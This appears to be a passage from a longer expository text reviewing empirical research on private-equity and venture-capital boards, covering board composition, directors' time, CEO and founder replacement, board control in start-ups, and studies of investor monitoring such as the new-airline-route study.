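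Boards shrank by one member on average, from a starting size of 6.5. Sponsors took 33% of the seats, and the share held by outside directors fell from more than 40% to less than 20%. On a board of five or six, that is roughly two people from the private-equity firm, one outsider at most, and managers in the remaining seats. Many boards had no outsider. The managers' share hardly changed at first but dropped sharply in later years, as sponsors took some of their seats.

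Board size falls less than the usual comparison between private-equity and listed boards suggests. Acharya and colleagues compared private-equity boards of seven or eight members with FTSE 100 boards, which averaged 11.4. Most American listed boards have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees (Jones 2025, *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*). But the companies that sponsors took private were much smaller, with a median value of $105 million, and their boards were already small before the buyout. Much of the difference in board size therefore reflects company size.

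Private-equity firms do not always shrink boards. Zhou (2015), in *Inside SMBOs' Boards*, studied British companies going through a second management buyout, in which a new group of managers and investors buys a company that has already been through one buyout. Boards tended to grow in deals with private-equity backing and to shrink in those without it. In both studies, though, the private-equity firm put more of its own people on the board.

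Sponsors in the British sample of 88 did not need board seats for control, since they held between 90% and 100% of the shares. Managers sometimes outnumbered them on the board, and the risk of a tied vote does not seem to have been a concern. A study that Cornelli and Karakaş cite found that American sponsors, by contrast, take a majority of the board. The number of sponsor directors in Britain is therefore a fair sign of how much attention the sponsor meant to give the company.

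Sponsors took a larger share of board seats at companies where the chief executive had changed during the purchase, and at those that were still unsold five years later or had gone bankrupt. Their share was also larger where the old board had many outside directors, which Cornelli and Karakaş treat as a sign of a complicated business. The researchers conclude that partners' time is scarce and that firms direct it to the hardest cases.

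On the selection and transfer view, sponsors work harder on the more promising companies, which would make active boards look effective even if they weren't. These results suggest that sponsors concentrate on difficult companies instead, in which case a plain comparison between more and less active boards would understate the value of activity. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company may still be unsold after five years because of bad luck or a bad board, and not because anyone expected trouble at the start. But the change of chief executive happened during the purchase, so later bad luck or a bad board is less likely to explain it.

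### What private-equity investors say they change

Mukharlyamov, Paul Gompers and Steven Kaplan surveyed 79 private-equity investors, who together managed more than $750 billion, and found that they regularly replace top managers. The investors say that to add value they put heavy emphasis on raising revenue, improving incentives and governance, making further acquisitions, cutting costs and selling companies at a high price.

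Much of that list goes beyond what a listed company's board normally does. But some of it, such as a well-timed sale, has little to do with oversight, and a sponsor with access to capital can fund acquisitions through a board that does nothing else.

Firms also differ a great deal in how they combine financial engineering (debt, valuation and managers' stakes), governance engineering (boards and monitoring) and operational engineering (changes to the business itself). The career histories of a firm's founders strongly influence its mix. A company that wants to copy "the private-equity board" therefore has several models to choose from, and the survey did not establish which performs best.

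The researchers reason that such successful investors have probably chosen practices that work, although cheap debt or good timing could also explain their success. The claims about involvement have some outside support. Cornelli and Karakaş read sponsors' websites and public statements, classified firms as active if they said they typically restructure their companies, and found that those firms took a larger share of board seats. Firms with long buyout experience did not behave differently from newer ones.

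### Venture investors: less time, frequent contact

Two comparable surveys of venture investors exist, about thirty years apart. For the first, Gorman and Sahlman sent questionnaires to 100 venture capitalists in late 1984 and got 49 back. *What do venture capitalists do?* (1989) reports that respondents spent about half their time on nine companies and sat on the boards of five of them. They spent 80 hours a year on site and 30 on the phone with each of those five.

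Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. The typical respondent held five board seats. Respondents worked 55 hours a week, including 18 on companies they had already backed and 22 on networking and finding new deals. Existing companies therefore took up a third of the working week, compared with half in a 1984 sample, but the two samples differ too much to be sure that the share fell.

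Over a 48-week year, 18 hours a week comes to 864 hours. That is 173 hours per company if the investor spends all of it on the five companies where they have a board seat, or 96 if they spread it over nine companies, as in 1984. The table compares these figures with those for other directors, counting a day as eight hours.

| Kind of director | Source | Hours a year per company |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executive, British private-equity company | Acharya and colleagues | 432 |
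| Non-executive, British listed company | Acharya and colleagues | 152 to 200 |
| Listed-company director, 2024 | Spencer Stuart | 242 |
| Private-company director of any kind, 2024 | Spencer Stuart | 148 |
| Venture capitalist, 1984 | *What do venture capitalists do?* | 110 |
| Venture capitalist, 2015–16 | Gompers and colleagues | 96 to 173 |

By these figures, venture investors give each company no more time than directors of listed companies do, and possibly less. Measured by hours, the popular picture of the engaged investor-director fits private equity much better than venture capital. But 110 hours go further in a start-up with 20 employees, where a director can know everyone, than 242 hours do in a bank with 250,000.

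In the first six months after investing, about 60% of the venture investors surveyed dealt with the company at least once a week, and more than a quarter did so several times a week. Fewer than one in eight were in contact once a month or less. Investors in young and more mature start-ups gave similar answers, which surprised the researchers.

Respondents also reported that, on average, they gave strategic guidance to 87% of their companies, introduced 72% to other investors and 69% to customers, and gave operational guidance to 65%. They helped 58% hire board members and 46% hire employees. Most of this is advice and introductions, and little resembles private-equity boards' close review of performance. Venture firms are not staffed for that kind of review. The average firm had 14 employees and about one junior investment professional for every two partners, so a venture director has much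 less analytical support than a private-equity director.

Investors who insist on board control also seem to put more work into their companies. Healthcare investors spent somewhat more time helping their companies than information-technology investors did, although they sat on slightly fewer boards. They were also far less willing to negotiate board control, which they ranked as their least negotiable term, while technology investors ranked it in the middle. This evidence compares only two industries, and a company testing a drug may simply need closer monitoring than one writing software.

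The sample leans towards successful investors. The researchers reached many respondents through their own business schools, where 19% to 37% of graduates working in venture capital replied, compared with 4% of the investors they found in a commercial database. They also ran some checks on honesty. More than 90% of respondents thought that unicorns, private start-ups worth over $1 billion, were overvalued, and investors who owned stakes in unicorns were just as likely to say so. Respondents reported that 15% of their investments ended in a stock-market listing, close to the 13% in the database. These checks make it less likely that respondents were boasting, but they don't test the reported hours, which were not logged.

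56% of respondents chose the company's team as the single most important reason for their successful investments. Only 1% chose the board of directors, and almost none chose their own contribution. Yet 27% had said that the help they give after investing creates more value than finding or selecting deals. Gompers and colleagues suggest that the two answers are consistent if part of that help is putting the right people in charge of the company.

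## When these boards replace chief executives and founders

Investors who believe their success depends on who runs a company can replace its managers. Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov (2022) report in *The Market for CEOs* that, in their earlier survey of 79 private-equity investors, 58% typically replaced senior managers and almost 43% called a new chief executive or finance chief an important source of value. A survey by the consultancy AlixPartners, *Nearly two-thirds of private equity firms replace portfolio company CEOs* (2026), found that only 9% of firms rarely do so.

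These answers fit the popular picture of a board that fires the chief executive after a few bad months. Private-equity firms, however, say they give managers longer to carry out a plan than the stock market would. Both can be true if the firms replace the chief executive around the time of the purchase and then leave the new one alone. The British evidence suggests this pattern, though it is much stronger for the early replacements than for the later patience.

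### Many changes at the start, fewer afterwards

Cornelli and Karakaş followed the chief executives of their 88 British companies as well as the boards. They separated changes of chief executive during the transition, which runs from the buyout announcement to the first settled board, from later ones. A change during the transition reflects a new owner's choice of manager, while a later one reflects the judgement of a board that has watched the chief executive at work. To allow for trends in the economy, they paired each company with a listed company of similar size in the same industry.

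The chief executive changed during the transition in 46 of the 88 buyouts (52%). Chief executive turnover then fell to 9.2% a year, from 14.5% before the buyout. At the paired listed companies, it was 16.5% a year in the earlier period and 14.4% in the later one.

Sponsors held these companies for 4.5 years on average. Over that time, the expected number of changes is

*buyout: 0.52 + 4.5 × 0.092 = 0.93*

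*paired listed company: 4.5 × 0.144 = 0.65*

Sponsors therefore changed chief executives more often than listed companies did, and more than half of their changes came at the start. This calculation leaves out changes at listed companies during the transition months. If the transition took a full year, including them would raise the listed figure to 0.79, still below the buyout figure. At these yearly rates, a listed company would take about ten years to have as many changes as a buyout, and few sponsors hold a company that long.

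The later fall is less certain than the early burst. The difference between 9.2% and 14.4% is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest in common use, which would be reached by chance one time in ten if there were no real difference. Over 83 companies and about 4.5 years each, these rates imply roughly 34 changes instead of 54.

More patient boards are only one possible reason for the fall in turnover. Cornelli and Karakaş count every change of chief executive, whether by dismissal or resignation. Managers who cannot cash in a large stake until the sponsor sells have a strong reason to stay, so fewer resignations may account for part of the fall. Leaving the stock exchange may also matter, since Gao, Harford and Li found in *CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms* that private companies in general change their chief executives less often than listed ones.

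American sponsors replaced chief executives early about as often. Gong and Wu (2011), in *CEO Turnover in Private Equity Sponsored Leveraged Buyouts*, studied 126 American buyouts between 1990 and 2006 and found that 51% had a new chief executive within two years of the announcement. Sponsors were more likely to replace the chief executive where the company had earned a low return on its assets before the buyout, and where it had little debt and a lot of undistributed cash. Jensen expected managers to waste money under these last two conditions. Sponsors also tended to replace entrenched chief executives, whom the boards of listed companies tend to leave in place.

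### Patience or better information

Economists often judge a board by its turnover-performance sensitivity, meaning how much more likely a chief executive is to lose the job after poor results. Research on listed companies found that this sensitivity is higher for boards with more outside directors. Outside directors may react more strongly to results because they see little else of the company, though many readers took the finding as a sign of good oversight.

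Suppose a company's profits halve because the price of a raw material has doubled. A director who comes in every other month hears the chief executive's explanation but can't easily check it. A director who has spent the year talking to the purchasing team knows whether a competent manager would have locked in the price in advance, and so can keep a good chief executive through a bad year or dismiss a poor one whose results happen to look fine.

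Sponsor directors offer a way to test this. Like good outside directors, they have no career ties to the chief executive, but they have far more money at stake and know the business from the inside, as managers do. Cornelli and Karakaş estimate that a larger share of sponsor directors led to fewer changes of chief executive after the transition, and to a weaker link between a falling profit margin and a change. They conclude that sponsor directors rely more on what they know about the company and less on last year's results, and so make fewer mistaken dismissals. The weaker link also appears when they look only at years in which the margin had just fallen, which they offer as evidence against another explanation, that larger stakes made chief executives work harder and gave boards less reason to act.

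However, the evidence for the weaker link is thin. Across all 320 company-years, the link did not differ reliably between buyouts and listed companies. The difference appears only in the 124 company-years from pairs in which the buyout had changed its chief executive during the transition. In those pairs, a falling margin had about ten times as much effect on the listed companies as on the buyouts. In the other pairs, the listed companies showed no reaction to falling margins. A listed company has little reason to treat its chief executive differently because of what happened at the buyout it is paired with, so chance probably explains much of the pattern.

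The effect of sponsor directors is also hard to estimate, because sponsors send more of their people to difficult companies, which are also the most likely to need a new chief executive. A plain comparison would therefore exaggerate how readily sponsor directors dismiss chief executives. To address this, Cornelli and Karakaş use an instrumental variable, the share of outside directors on the board before the buyout, which they treat as a sign of a complicated business that will need more of the sponsor's people. Because the business is about as complicated after the buyout as before, they argue that its complexity should affect the *change* in turnover only through the sponsor's involvement.

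This method works only if the instrument predicts sponsor involvement well. By a common rule of thumb, its t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) should be above about 3.2, but here it is between 1.9 and 2.3. Weak instruments can produce badly exaggerated estimates, and this estimate looks exaggerated because it implies that giving sponsors another 10% of the board seats would cut turnover by about 16 percentage points a year, more than the entire turnover rate before the buyout.

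The instrument probably also affects turnover in ways other than through sponsor involvement. If outside directors dismiss chief executives more readily after poor results, as the earlier research found, companies with many outside directors may have had more turnover before the buyout. The buyout removed most of those directors, so turnover would have dropped furthest in these companies whatever the sponsors did.

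Cornelli and Karakaş also ask whether companies with more sponsor directors did better. They found reliable accounts for only 57 or 67 of the 88 companies, depending on the measure, and for fewer when measuring profit margin. Companies with more sponsor directors had larger gains in profit margin and in operating profit relative to assets, but not in operating profit relative to sales. When gains are measured against those of the paired listed companies, only the link with profit margin remains, again at the 10% level and with the same instrument. Their interpretation is reasonable, but confirming it would require a record of what directors knew.

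### Bad luck and bad management in 473 companies

Such a record exists for companies in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a public bank set up to help formerly communist countries become market economies, invested in 43 private-equity funds, which held stakes in 473 companies across 19 countries. Twice a year the bank's staff wrote a confidential report on each company, using interviews, site visits, accounts and the funds' own notes of board meetings. Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist (2012) had full access to these reports for *Monitoring Managers*, so they could see what directors thought of a chief executive before the directors decided whether to keep that person.

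The reports also show whether a chief executive was fired or chose to leave, which outsiders normally have to guess. Of the companies' 665 chief executives over the period, boards fired 181, and only 11 left against the board's wishes.

The researchers distinguish hard information, which a director could prove to others, from soft information, which is not easily proved. Their hard information is the company's performance against its yearly budget, scored from 1 to 5. Their soft information is what directors said about the chief executive's competence and the causes of poor results.

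Soft information mattered much more than budget results. A chief executive whom directors had called incompetent was 30.6 percentage points more likely to lose the job the following year, against an average yearly rate of 6.8%. A one-step drop on the budget scale, for example from meeting the budget to missing it, raised the likelihood by 8.5 points. The two kinds of information often conflicted. In 46% of cases in which directors first called a chief executive incompetent, the company had just met or beaten its budget. In 89% of cases in which a company missed its targets, directors did not go on to call the chief executive incompetent.

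Boards did not punish bad luck, such as a fire that destroyed a company's warehouses and main factory. They also did not fire people for honest mistakes, such as buying protection against a rising currency shortly before it fell. They were more likely to add managers instead. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan, whose research both Cornelli papers cite, found that the boards of listed companies do fire chief executives after a bad year for the whole industry.

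Directors may call someone incompetent to justify a dismissal they have already decided on. Cornelli and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing directors' opinions in one year with dismissals in the next. They also found that directors complained about competence in about 7% of company-years both before and after the law allowed boards to act on such complaints, so the complaints were probably not just excuses.

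Under the old company laws, only a shareholder vote could remove a chief executive. Thirteen of the countries changed their laws at different times to let boards do so. In the five years before the change, chief executives were fired in 3.2% of company-years. The rate rose to 13.3% in the year the new law took effect and averaged about 9% afterward.

Before the reform, a chief executive judged incompetent was 22.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed in a given year. The reform added another 26.2 points but did not change the effect of missing the budget. A fund that has lost faith in a chief executive can show a missed budget to a shareholders' meeting, but a year of frustrating conversations is harder to convey to shareholders than to fellow directors, who have had the same conversations.

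The funds' stakes averaged only 34%, and 79% of the investments were minority holdings. The reform made no difference to how funds with a majority treated a chief executive they thought incompetent, since they could already outvote everyone else. After the reform, minority funds were as likely as majority funds to act on what they knew. On this evidence, directors who know a company well act on that knowledge only when they also have the power to dismiss the chief executive, and the law can give them some of the power that otherwise comes from a majority of the votes. However, every fund in the sample had a large stake and so a reason to care.

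Firing the chief executive also seems to have helped. Boards dismiss chief executives when companies are doing badly, so in a plain comparison, companies did no better after a dismissal and possibly did worse. To correct for this, Cornelli and colleagues used the law changes as an instrumental variable. They counted a company as successful if the fund sold it or listed its shares, or if it met its budget. They estimated that a dismissal nearly doubled the chance of success on one measure, and on another took a company from missing its targets to beating them the next year.

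Governments in these countries were reforming many things at once, so something else might have improved the companies' performance. The researchers control for economic growth, stock prices and an index of market reforms. Five other countries also provide a good check, because they passed a weaker law that gave boards the power only if shareholders amended the company's charter. No company in the sample amended its charter, and dismissals in those countries did not rise.

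The estimate applies to dismissals that the new laws made possible, those of chief executives whom directors already wanted to remove but could not. Removing them may well have brought larger gains than an ordinary dismissal would in Britain or America, where boards have long had this power.

### Whom American sponsors hire

The best recent evidence on buyouts covers much larger companies. Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov, two of whom have advised private-equity firms or their investors, tracked 192 American buyouts made between 2010 and 2016, each worth more than $1 billion. By the end of 2021, 136 of the companies (71%) had hired a new chief executive, and 53 of those had hired a second. That makes 189 changes, or 0.98 per company, close to the British figure of 0.93, although the researchers followed the American companies for longer.

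After the first year, the American companies changed their chief executives at a rate of 14.2% a year, compared with 11.7% in an earlier study of listed companies. But in Britain, the rate after the transition was well below that of listed companies.

| Study | Buyouts | Early or total changes | Yearly rate afterwards | Rate in listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelli and Karakaş | 88 British, 1998–2003 | 52% during the transition | 9.2% | 14.4% |
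| Gong and Wu | 126 American, 1990–2006 | 51% within two years of the announcement | Not given | Not given |
| Gompers and colleagues | 192 American, 2010–2016 | 71% by the end of 2021 | 14.2% | 11.7% |

Several differences could explain this. The American companies were bigger, and nearly half were bought from another private-equity firm, so some had already had one round of changes. The researchers also took their turnover rate for listed companies from other work instead of pairing each buyout with a similar company. NBER's summary of the research, *C-Suite Differences* (2023), gives 15.4% as the turnover rate in the first year, but in the paper that is the yearly average with the first year included.

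High early turnover of chief executives therefore appears in both countries, but boards' later patience with them may be specific to the British sample. A listed company can't safely assume that copying a private-equity board will make it slower to dismiss its chief executive.

Sponsors also hire chief executives from outside more often than large public companies do. More than 76% of the first new chief executives came from outside the company, and 68% had never been an executive or director there. At S&P 500 companies, 72% of new chief executives are internal promotions. Size does not explain much of the gap, because even in the smaller half of the S&P 500, only 32% of new chief executives came from outside.

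Two thirds of the outside hires came straight from listed companies, and nearly 79% had worked in the same industry. A listed company's board could have hired the same people, but it might have had to pay them more than listed companies usually do. Gompers and colleagues estimate that these chief executives earned an average of $9.4 million to $17.3 million a year, depending on their stake, while chief executives of listed companies of similar size averaged $5.7 million by one measure and $6.8 million by another. Nearly all the extra pay depends on the company's sale price. For example, if a $2.5 billion buyout with $950 million of equity returns 2.5 times that equity, the profit is $1,425 million, and a chief executive entitled to 3% of the gain receives about $43 million.

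The researchers offer three possible reasons for the difference in hiring. Very large companies may have enough talent inside, sponsors may care more about finding the best person, and sponsors may be better able to pay for an outsider's move. The researchers cannot distinguish between these reasons with their data. They rule out a fourth, that sponsors were rescuing failing companies. The 58 companies in the sample that had been listed performed about as well as their industries before the buyout, and past performance did not predict which companies would hire from outside.

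Returns varied with the timing of a change. Sponsors who never changed the chief executive made 2.85 times their money on average, and those who did made about 2.4 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Deals that brought in an outsider in the first year returned the most, at 3.09 times, and those that did so after more than two years returned 2.15 times. Late changes often follow disappointing results, so the low figure is weak evidence on whether the new chief executive helped. The first-year figure is more informative, because the sponsor had often planned the change at the time of the purchase. But good companies also attract good outsiders more easily, and the first-year deals' advantage over other deals is significant only at the 10% level.

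### Founders of start-ups

Replacing the head of a start-up usually means replacing a founder, who may own a large share of the company, have recruited most of the staff and understand the product better than anyone. Venture investors also have fewer votes than buyout sponsors. Lerner (1995), in *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms*, reasoned that if venture capitalists watch managers, they should join boards when a company most needs watching. He found that the number of venture capitalists on the board rises around a change of chief executive, while the number of other outsiders stays the same. The new directors may have forced the change or joined to help the company through it.

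*Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (Hellmann and Puri, 2002) compares Silicon Valley start-ups with and without venture capital. Those with it were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner, whether or not the founder seemed to agree. The difference could arise because venture capitalists prefer companies that plan to grow fast and would have needed a professional manager anyway.

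CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) summarises research which found that prominent investors, rather than venture money as such, drove the replacement of chief executives. The researchers first interviewed professional financiers, whose answers suggested that experience, reputation and industry contacts mattered most. The researchers then measured an investor's prominence by its past dealings with other financiers. The working paper, *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup*, compares matched start-ups and finds that the successors tend to be experienced outsiders. Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data, however, and prominent investors may be better at spotting start-ups that are about to outgrow their founders.

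*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) is the most careful attempt to measure how replacing founders affects performance. It covers 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008, 15% of which replaced at least one founder. Almost 40% of the replaced founders appear to have stayed on in another role. Ewens advised and had invested in the venture firm that supplied the financing data.

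In a simple comparison, start-ups that replaced a founder were less likely to end in a sale or stock-market listing, but investors may have replaced founders in companies that were already in trouble. Ewens and Marx therefore looked for something that made founders easier or harder to replace, whatever the state of the company. They used changes in how strictly fourteen American states enforced non-compete agreements, contracts that stop an employee from leaving to work for a competitor. Some states became tougher and others more lenient. Where enforcement grew tougher, start-ups found it harder to hire experienced executives from elsewhere and replaced fewer founders.

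The result then reversed, and replacing a founder made a listing or an attractive sale more likely. The effect was larger for founders in top jobs than in lower ones, and larger when the replaced founder left the company altogether. The researchers conclude that replacing founders is one way venture capitalists add value.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that non-compete laws affect start-ups only through the replacement of founders, which is hard to accept in full. Tougher enforcement also makes it harder for a start-up to hire engineers and salespeople from rivals, which could hurt its chances even if the founder stays. The estimated benefit of replacing founders would then include gains that came from easier hiring in general. But tougher enforcement also helps a start-up keep its own staff, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which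 effect is larger.

*New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* (Thompson and Chen, 2015) helps to explain why simple comparisons make replacing founders look so harmful. It covers 4,172 Danish start-ups, almost none of them venture-backed. Thompson and Chen argue that start-ups replace founders partly because a founder's ability does not match the quality of the business, and that replacement is most common among the worst and best performers. In their account, more able managers take over from weak founders, and less able managers from strong ones. Their results fit this account. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

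Losing a founder can also do great damage. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022) studies the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs, which are about as close to random removals as researchers can get. Growth and profitability fell sharply and stayed low. Small start-ups often closed, and larger ones lost about 60% of their sales on average. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) uses American census records and finds that founders' departures, including those caused by early death, significantly increase employee turnover, especially among people who had worked with the founder for a long time.

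These findings don't rule out that replacing a founder can help a company. Death removes good and bad founders alike, with no successor ready, whereas a board chooses which founder to replace and can wait until it has found someone better. But the findings do show how much a board risks if it misjudges a founder. The effect on staff is stronger in older and larger start-ups, and Ewens and Malenko found that venture investors mostly gain control of the board in later financing rounds, so more employees are likely to follow a founder out by the time investors have the votes to remove them.

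## Whether venture investors' involvement improves start-ups

Venture investors sometimes go as far as replacing a founder, but researchers have also tested whether their everyday involvement, such as advice and visits, improves start-ups. The effect may depend on how much say investors have on the board, because advice from a director who controls the vote is hard to ignore.

### Who has the casting vote

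Ewens and Malenko found that control of a start-up's board usually passes from executives to investors over several financing rounds. They count a side as controlling the board if it holds more than half the seats, or exactly half while the other side holds fewer. Investors take control mostly by adding seats. Between the first round and the fourth, the average number of investors on the board rises from 1.3 to 3.1, while the number of executives barely changes.

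Founders' shrinking stakes explain only part of the shift in board control to investors. Ewens and Malenko find that control still moves to investors after they account for the size of the founder's remaining stake.

After the second round, the median board has two executives, two investors and one independent director with the casting vote. The investor in the earlier example paid $10 million for preferred shares equal to a quarter of the company. Suppose the company now has an offer of $12 million, and that carrying on gives it a one-in-five chance of selling for $100 million and otherwise leaves it worth nothing. Carrying on is worth $20 million on average, so the company should refuse the offer. But the investor would get $10 million by selling now and only $5 million on average by waiting.

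If the chance of the big sale is only one in ten, carrying on is worth $10 million and the company should sell. In that case the founders and employees have the wrong incentive, because they would share $2 million from selling now and $7.5 million on average from waiting. A board that either side controls will sometimes make the wrong choice, and a fifth director with less to gain either way may choose better.

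Ewens and Malenko build on a theory by the legal scholar Broughman, in which the independent director can steer the board to a compromise. For example, an investor may want an early stock-market listing to help raise their next fund, while a founder may want a later one to avoid the pressures of being public. The best date may lie in between. If both expect a fair decision, the investor is more willing to invest money and the founder to invest years of work.

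Some of the evidence fits this account. In 71% of cases where founders lose control of the board, neither side controls it at first, and investors gain control only later. Independent directors are more common where conflict is more likely. On average, 37% of boards include an independent director, and the likelihood is 7.5 percentage points higher if one of the first investors has a record of replacing chief executives. If the investor has backed the same founder before, an independent director is less likely to hold the casting vote.

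Independent directors are not always neutral. About 20% of them at the first round, and 30% at the fourth, had a past professional connection to the investors or, much more rarely, to the executives. When Ewens and Malenko counted connected directors as allies of the side they knew, investors controlled 10% to 13% of the boards that had been classed as having no controlling side. But a quarter of independent directors are former founders, who may sympathise with the person running the company.

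Investor control became less common over the period, apparently because start-ups needed less money and more investors wanted to fund them. In the kinds of start-up that benefited most from Amazon's cloud computing, founder control at the first venture round rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to other start-ups (the average was 36%), and investor control fell by 7.3 points (the average was 29%).

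Meanwhile, deregulation in 1996 made it easier for start-ups to raise money in other states, and mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds began to invest in start-ups directly. Ewens and Malenko measured investors' bargaining power by the average stake they obtained in early rounds in the same industry a year earlier. When that stake was in its highest quartile, founders controlled boards 13 percentage points less often than in ordinary times, and investors 11 points more often. Founders gained control largely because money was plentiful, so the trend is weak evidence about which kind of board works better.

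The data come mainly from forms that start-ups file with the American securities regulator when they raise private money. Californian start-ups that raise money only within the state can avoid filing, so California accounts for 39% of the start-ups in the sample but 50% of similar start-ups outside it. The data stop in 2017 because fewer and fewer start-ups were filing.

Board control also affects how the proceeds of a sale are divided. Ewens and Malenko cite research by Broughman and Fried on sales of venture-backed companies. Where investors did not control the board, common shareholders were more likely to receive something before the investors had received the full amount due on their preferred shares. The investors needed the other directors' votes and gave up some of the money to get them. Some of what investors gain from a board majority is therefore a larger share of the sale price,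 which does not make the company more valuable.

### New flights between investors and companies

Lerner also found that venture capitalists are more likely to sit on the boards of companies near them. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) used new direct flights to study what happens when companies become easier for their existing investors to reach.

Bernstein and colleagues studied 22,986 American start-ups and their 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. They define the lead investor, normally the one that watches the company most closely, as the firm that has been invested the longest. In 1,131 investor-company pairs, a new airline route shortened the round trip between them, which took about twelve hours, by an average of 126 minutes. That saving could determine whether the investor stayed overnight.

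Bernstein and colleagues study companies whose venture investors could reach them faster after an airline started a new route. One was Anesta, a drug developer in Salt Lake City with an investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The fastest route from Boston involved changing planes in Chicago until Delta started a direct flight in 1988. The study compares the change in Anesta's patents after 1988 with the change at companies whose investors' journeys had not become shorter.

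Salt Lake City might have been booming in 1988, which could have attracted both the airline and good scientists. Bernstein and colleagues therefore control for anything that affected all start-ups in the company's or the investor's metropolitan area in a given year. Systemed, another Salt Lake City drug company, helps show what was happening locally because its New York investor could already fly there direct. They also control for fixed differences between company-investor pairs and for the company's age and stage of development.

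"The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring" (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) found that start-ups innovated more and were more likely to go public or be acquired after new airline routes shortened the trip between them and their investors. These gains were concentrated in routes to the lead investor rather than to other investors, who mostly supply money and leave the monitoring to the lead. In Gorman and Sahlman's 1984 survey, venture capitalists spent ten times as many hours on a company when they led the investment.

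| Outcome in a year | New flight to the lead investor | New flight to another investor |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | +3.1% | −1.3% |
| Citations per patent | +5.8% | −2.1% |
| Chance of a stock-market listing | +1.0 percentage points | +0.8 points |
| Chance of a listing or a sale for more than $25 million | +1.4 percentage points | +1.4 points |

The estimated effects of flights to lead investors are all statistically significant, including those on patents and citations. None of the estimates for flights to passive investors is significant, although those flights connected the companies to similar cities.

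In further checks on the patent results, Bernstein and colleagues found that companies about to gain a flight were not already doing better the year before, and that the improvement became clear only one to two years after the flight began. In case some start-ups had persuaded an airline to serve their city, the researchers also looked at routes that began because airlines merged or opened new hubs, which a start-up could hardly have caused. These routes made up about 15% of the total, and their estimated effects were larger, at 5.4% for patents and 11.6% for citations. When the researchers gave each company an imaginary investor in San Francisco, San Jose, Boston or New York, flights to that investor's city had no effect, so the benefit does not seem to come from easier access to a technology centre.

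The effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large for early-stage companies as for later-stage ones, which fits the idea that a director's time has more effect in a small company. Savings of more than an hour had a clearer effect than shorter ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

### How large the gains were

The patent gain is small in absolute terms. Companies that gained a flight applied for an average of 0.28 patents a year (counting only applications that eventually succeeded), so most had none in most years. To include those years, Bernstein and colleagues added one to each count before taking logarithms, so the 3.1% gain applies to the count plus one. For a company with the average 0.28 patents, that is about 0.04 more a year, or one extra patent every 25 years.

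The increase in investors' visits was also small, however. In a separate check on airline tickets, the number of passengers between two cities rose by about 15% after a new route opened. In the researchers' survey, the median venture capitalist visited each company six times a year. If investors responded as other travellers did, a new flight meant roughly one extra visit a year. One extra patent for every 25 extra visits would be a respectable return for a technology company, though this estimate combines figures from different people and periods.

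The exit results look much larger. In the database that Gompers and colleagues used to check their survey, 13% of investments ended in a listing. The average company stays in the airline sample for about five years, so about 2.5% would list each year. An extra percentage point would raise that rate by two fifths, and it would be surprising if two hours' less travel did that much.

Part of the estimated effect may come from how the sample is constructed. Companies leave it when they list or are sold, so any company that gained a flight had done neither before the flight began. Any exit therefore had to come afterwards, whether or not the flight made a difference. The comparison companies and the adjustment for age correct for some of this, but possibly not all.

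Two other results strengthen the suspicion that the exit estimates are distorted. When Bernstein and colleagues looked only at companies that gained a flight at some point, the estimated effect rose to 2.5 percentage points for listings and 3.8 points for all successful exits. The distortion should be worst in this group, because none of these companies could have exited before its flight began. Flights to passive investors also appear to raise the chance of a successful exit by as much as flights to lead investors do, though that estimate is less precise. The patent and citation results are stronger evidence that involvement helps, because they avoid this distortion. A company can file patents both before and after a flight.

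### What the flights leave open

Nobody recorded how often the investors flew, so Bernstein and colleagues sent a survey to 2,109 alumni of their own universities who had worked in venture capital, and received 306 replies. Of these, 83% agreed that a new direct flight would make them visit a company more often, and 89% that it would make it easier to go when a visit was most useful. Fewer, 72%, thought it would improve communication with the company, which the researchers attributed to better technology. Respondents who wanted to look diligent may have understated how much flights matter, because admitting it suggests that they give distant companies less attention.

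Even if the visits happened, they may not have involved board work. An investor on site might be advising the founder, interviewing a candidate for head of sales, introducing a customer or attending a board meeting, and we cannot tell from the study which of these produced the patents. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress. Many software companies file few, and a company may file more because its investor recommends it, without inventing anything more. The rise in citations reduces this worry, since such extra patents would tend to lower the average number of citations per patent.

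The companies that gained a flight were also unusual. They were 1,236 miles from their lead investor on average and had fewer patents and less funding than other start-ups. Long distances were common, with about 40% of the start-ups in the sample more than 500 miles from their lead investor, but an extra visit may matter less to a company whose investor is nearby.

The data end in 2006, before video calls became routine and just as founders were starting to gain more control of boards. Investors who spotted a problem on a visit in the 1980s and 1990s may have been better able to act on it than investors are today.

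The investors had chosen their companies before the flights existed, so the gain in patents cannot come from picking better companies. This is evidence against a strict version of the selection and transfer view. It is less useful for choosing between the other two views. A lead investor usually gets the first board seat, has the most influence and may also have a large stake, so its visits could matter because of its habits or its incentives.

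### Choosing companies and helping them

Sørensen (2007), in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, asked why companies with more experienced venture investors are more likely to list on a stock exchange. Experienced investors may help companies more (influence), or they may get to invest in better companies (sorting). Sørensen found that both mattered and that sorting was almost twice as important.

If companies backed by experienced investors went public 9 percentage points more often than those backed by inexperienced ones, about 6 points would come from investing in better companies and about 3 from helping them more.

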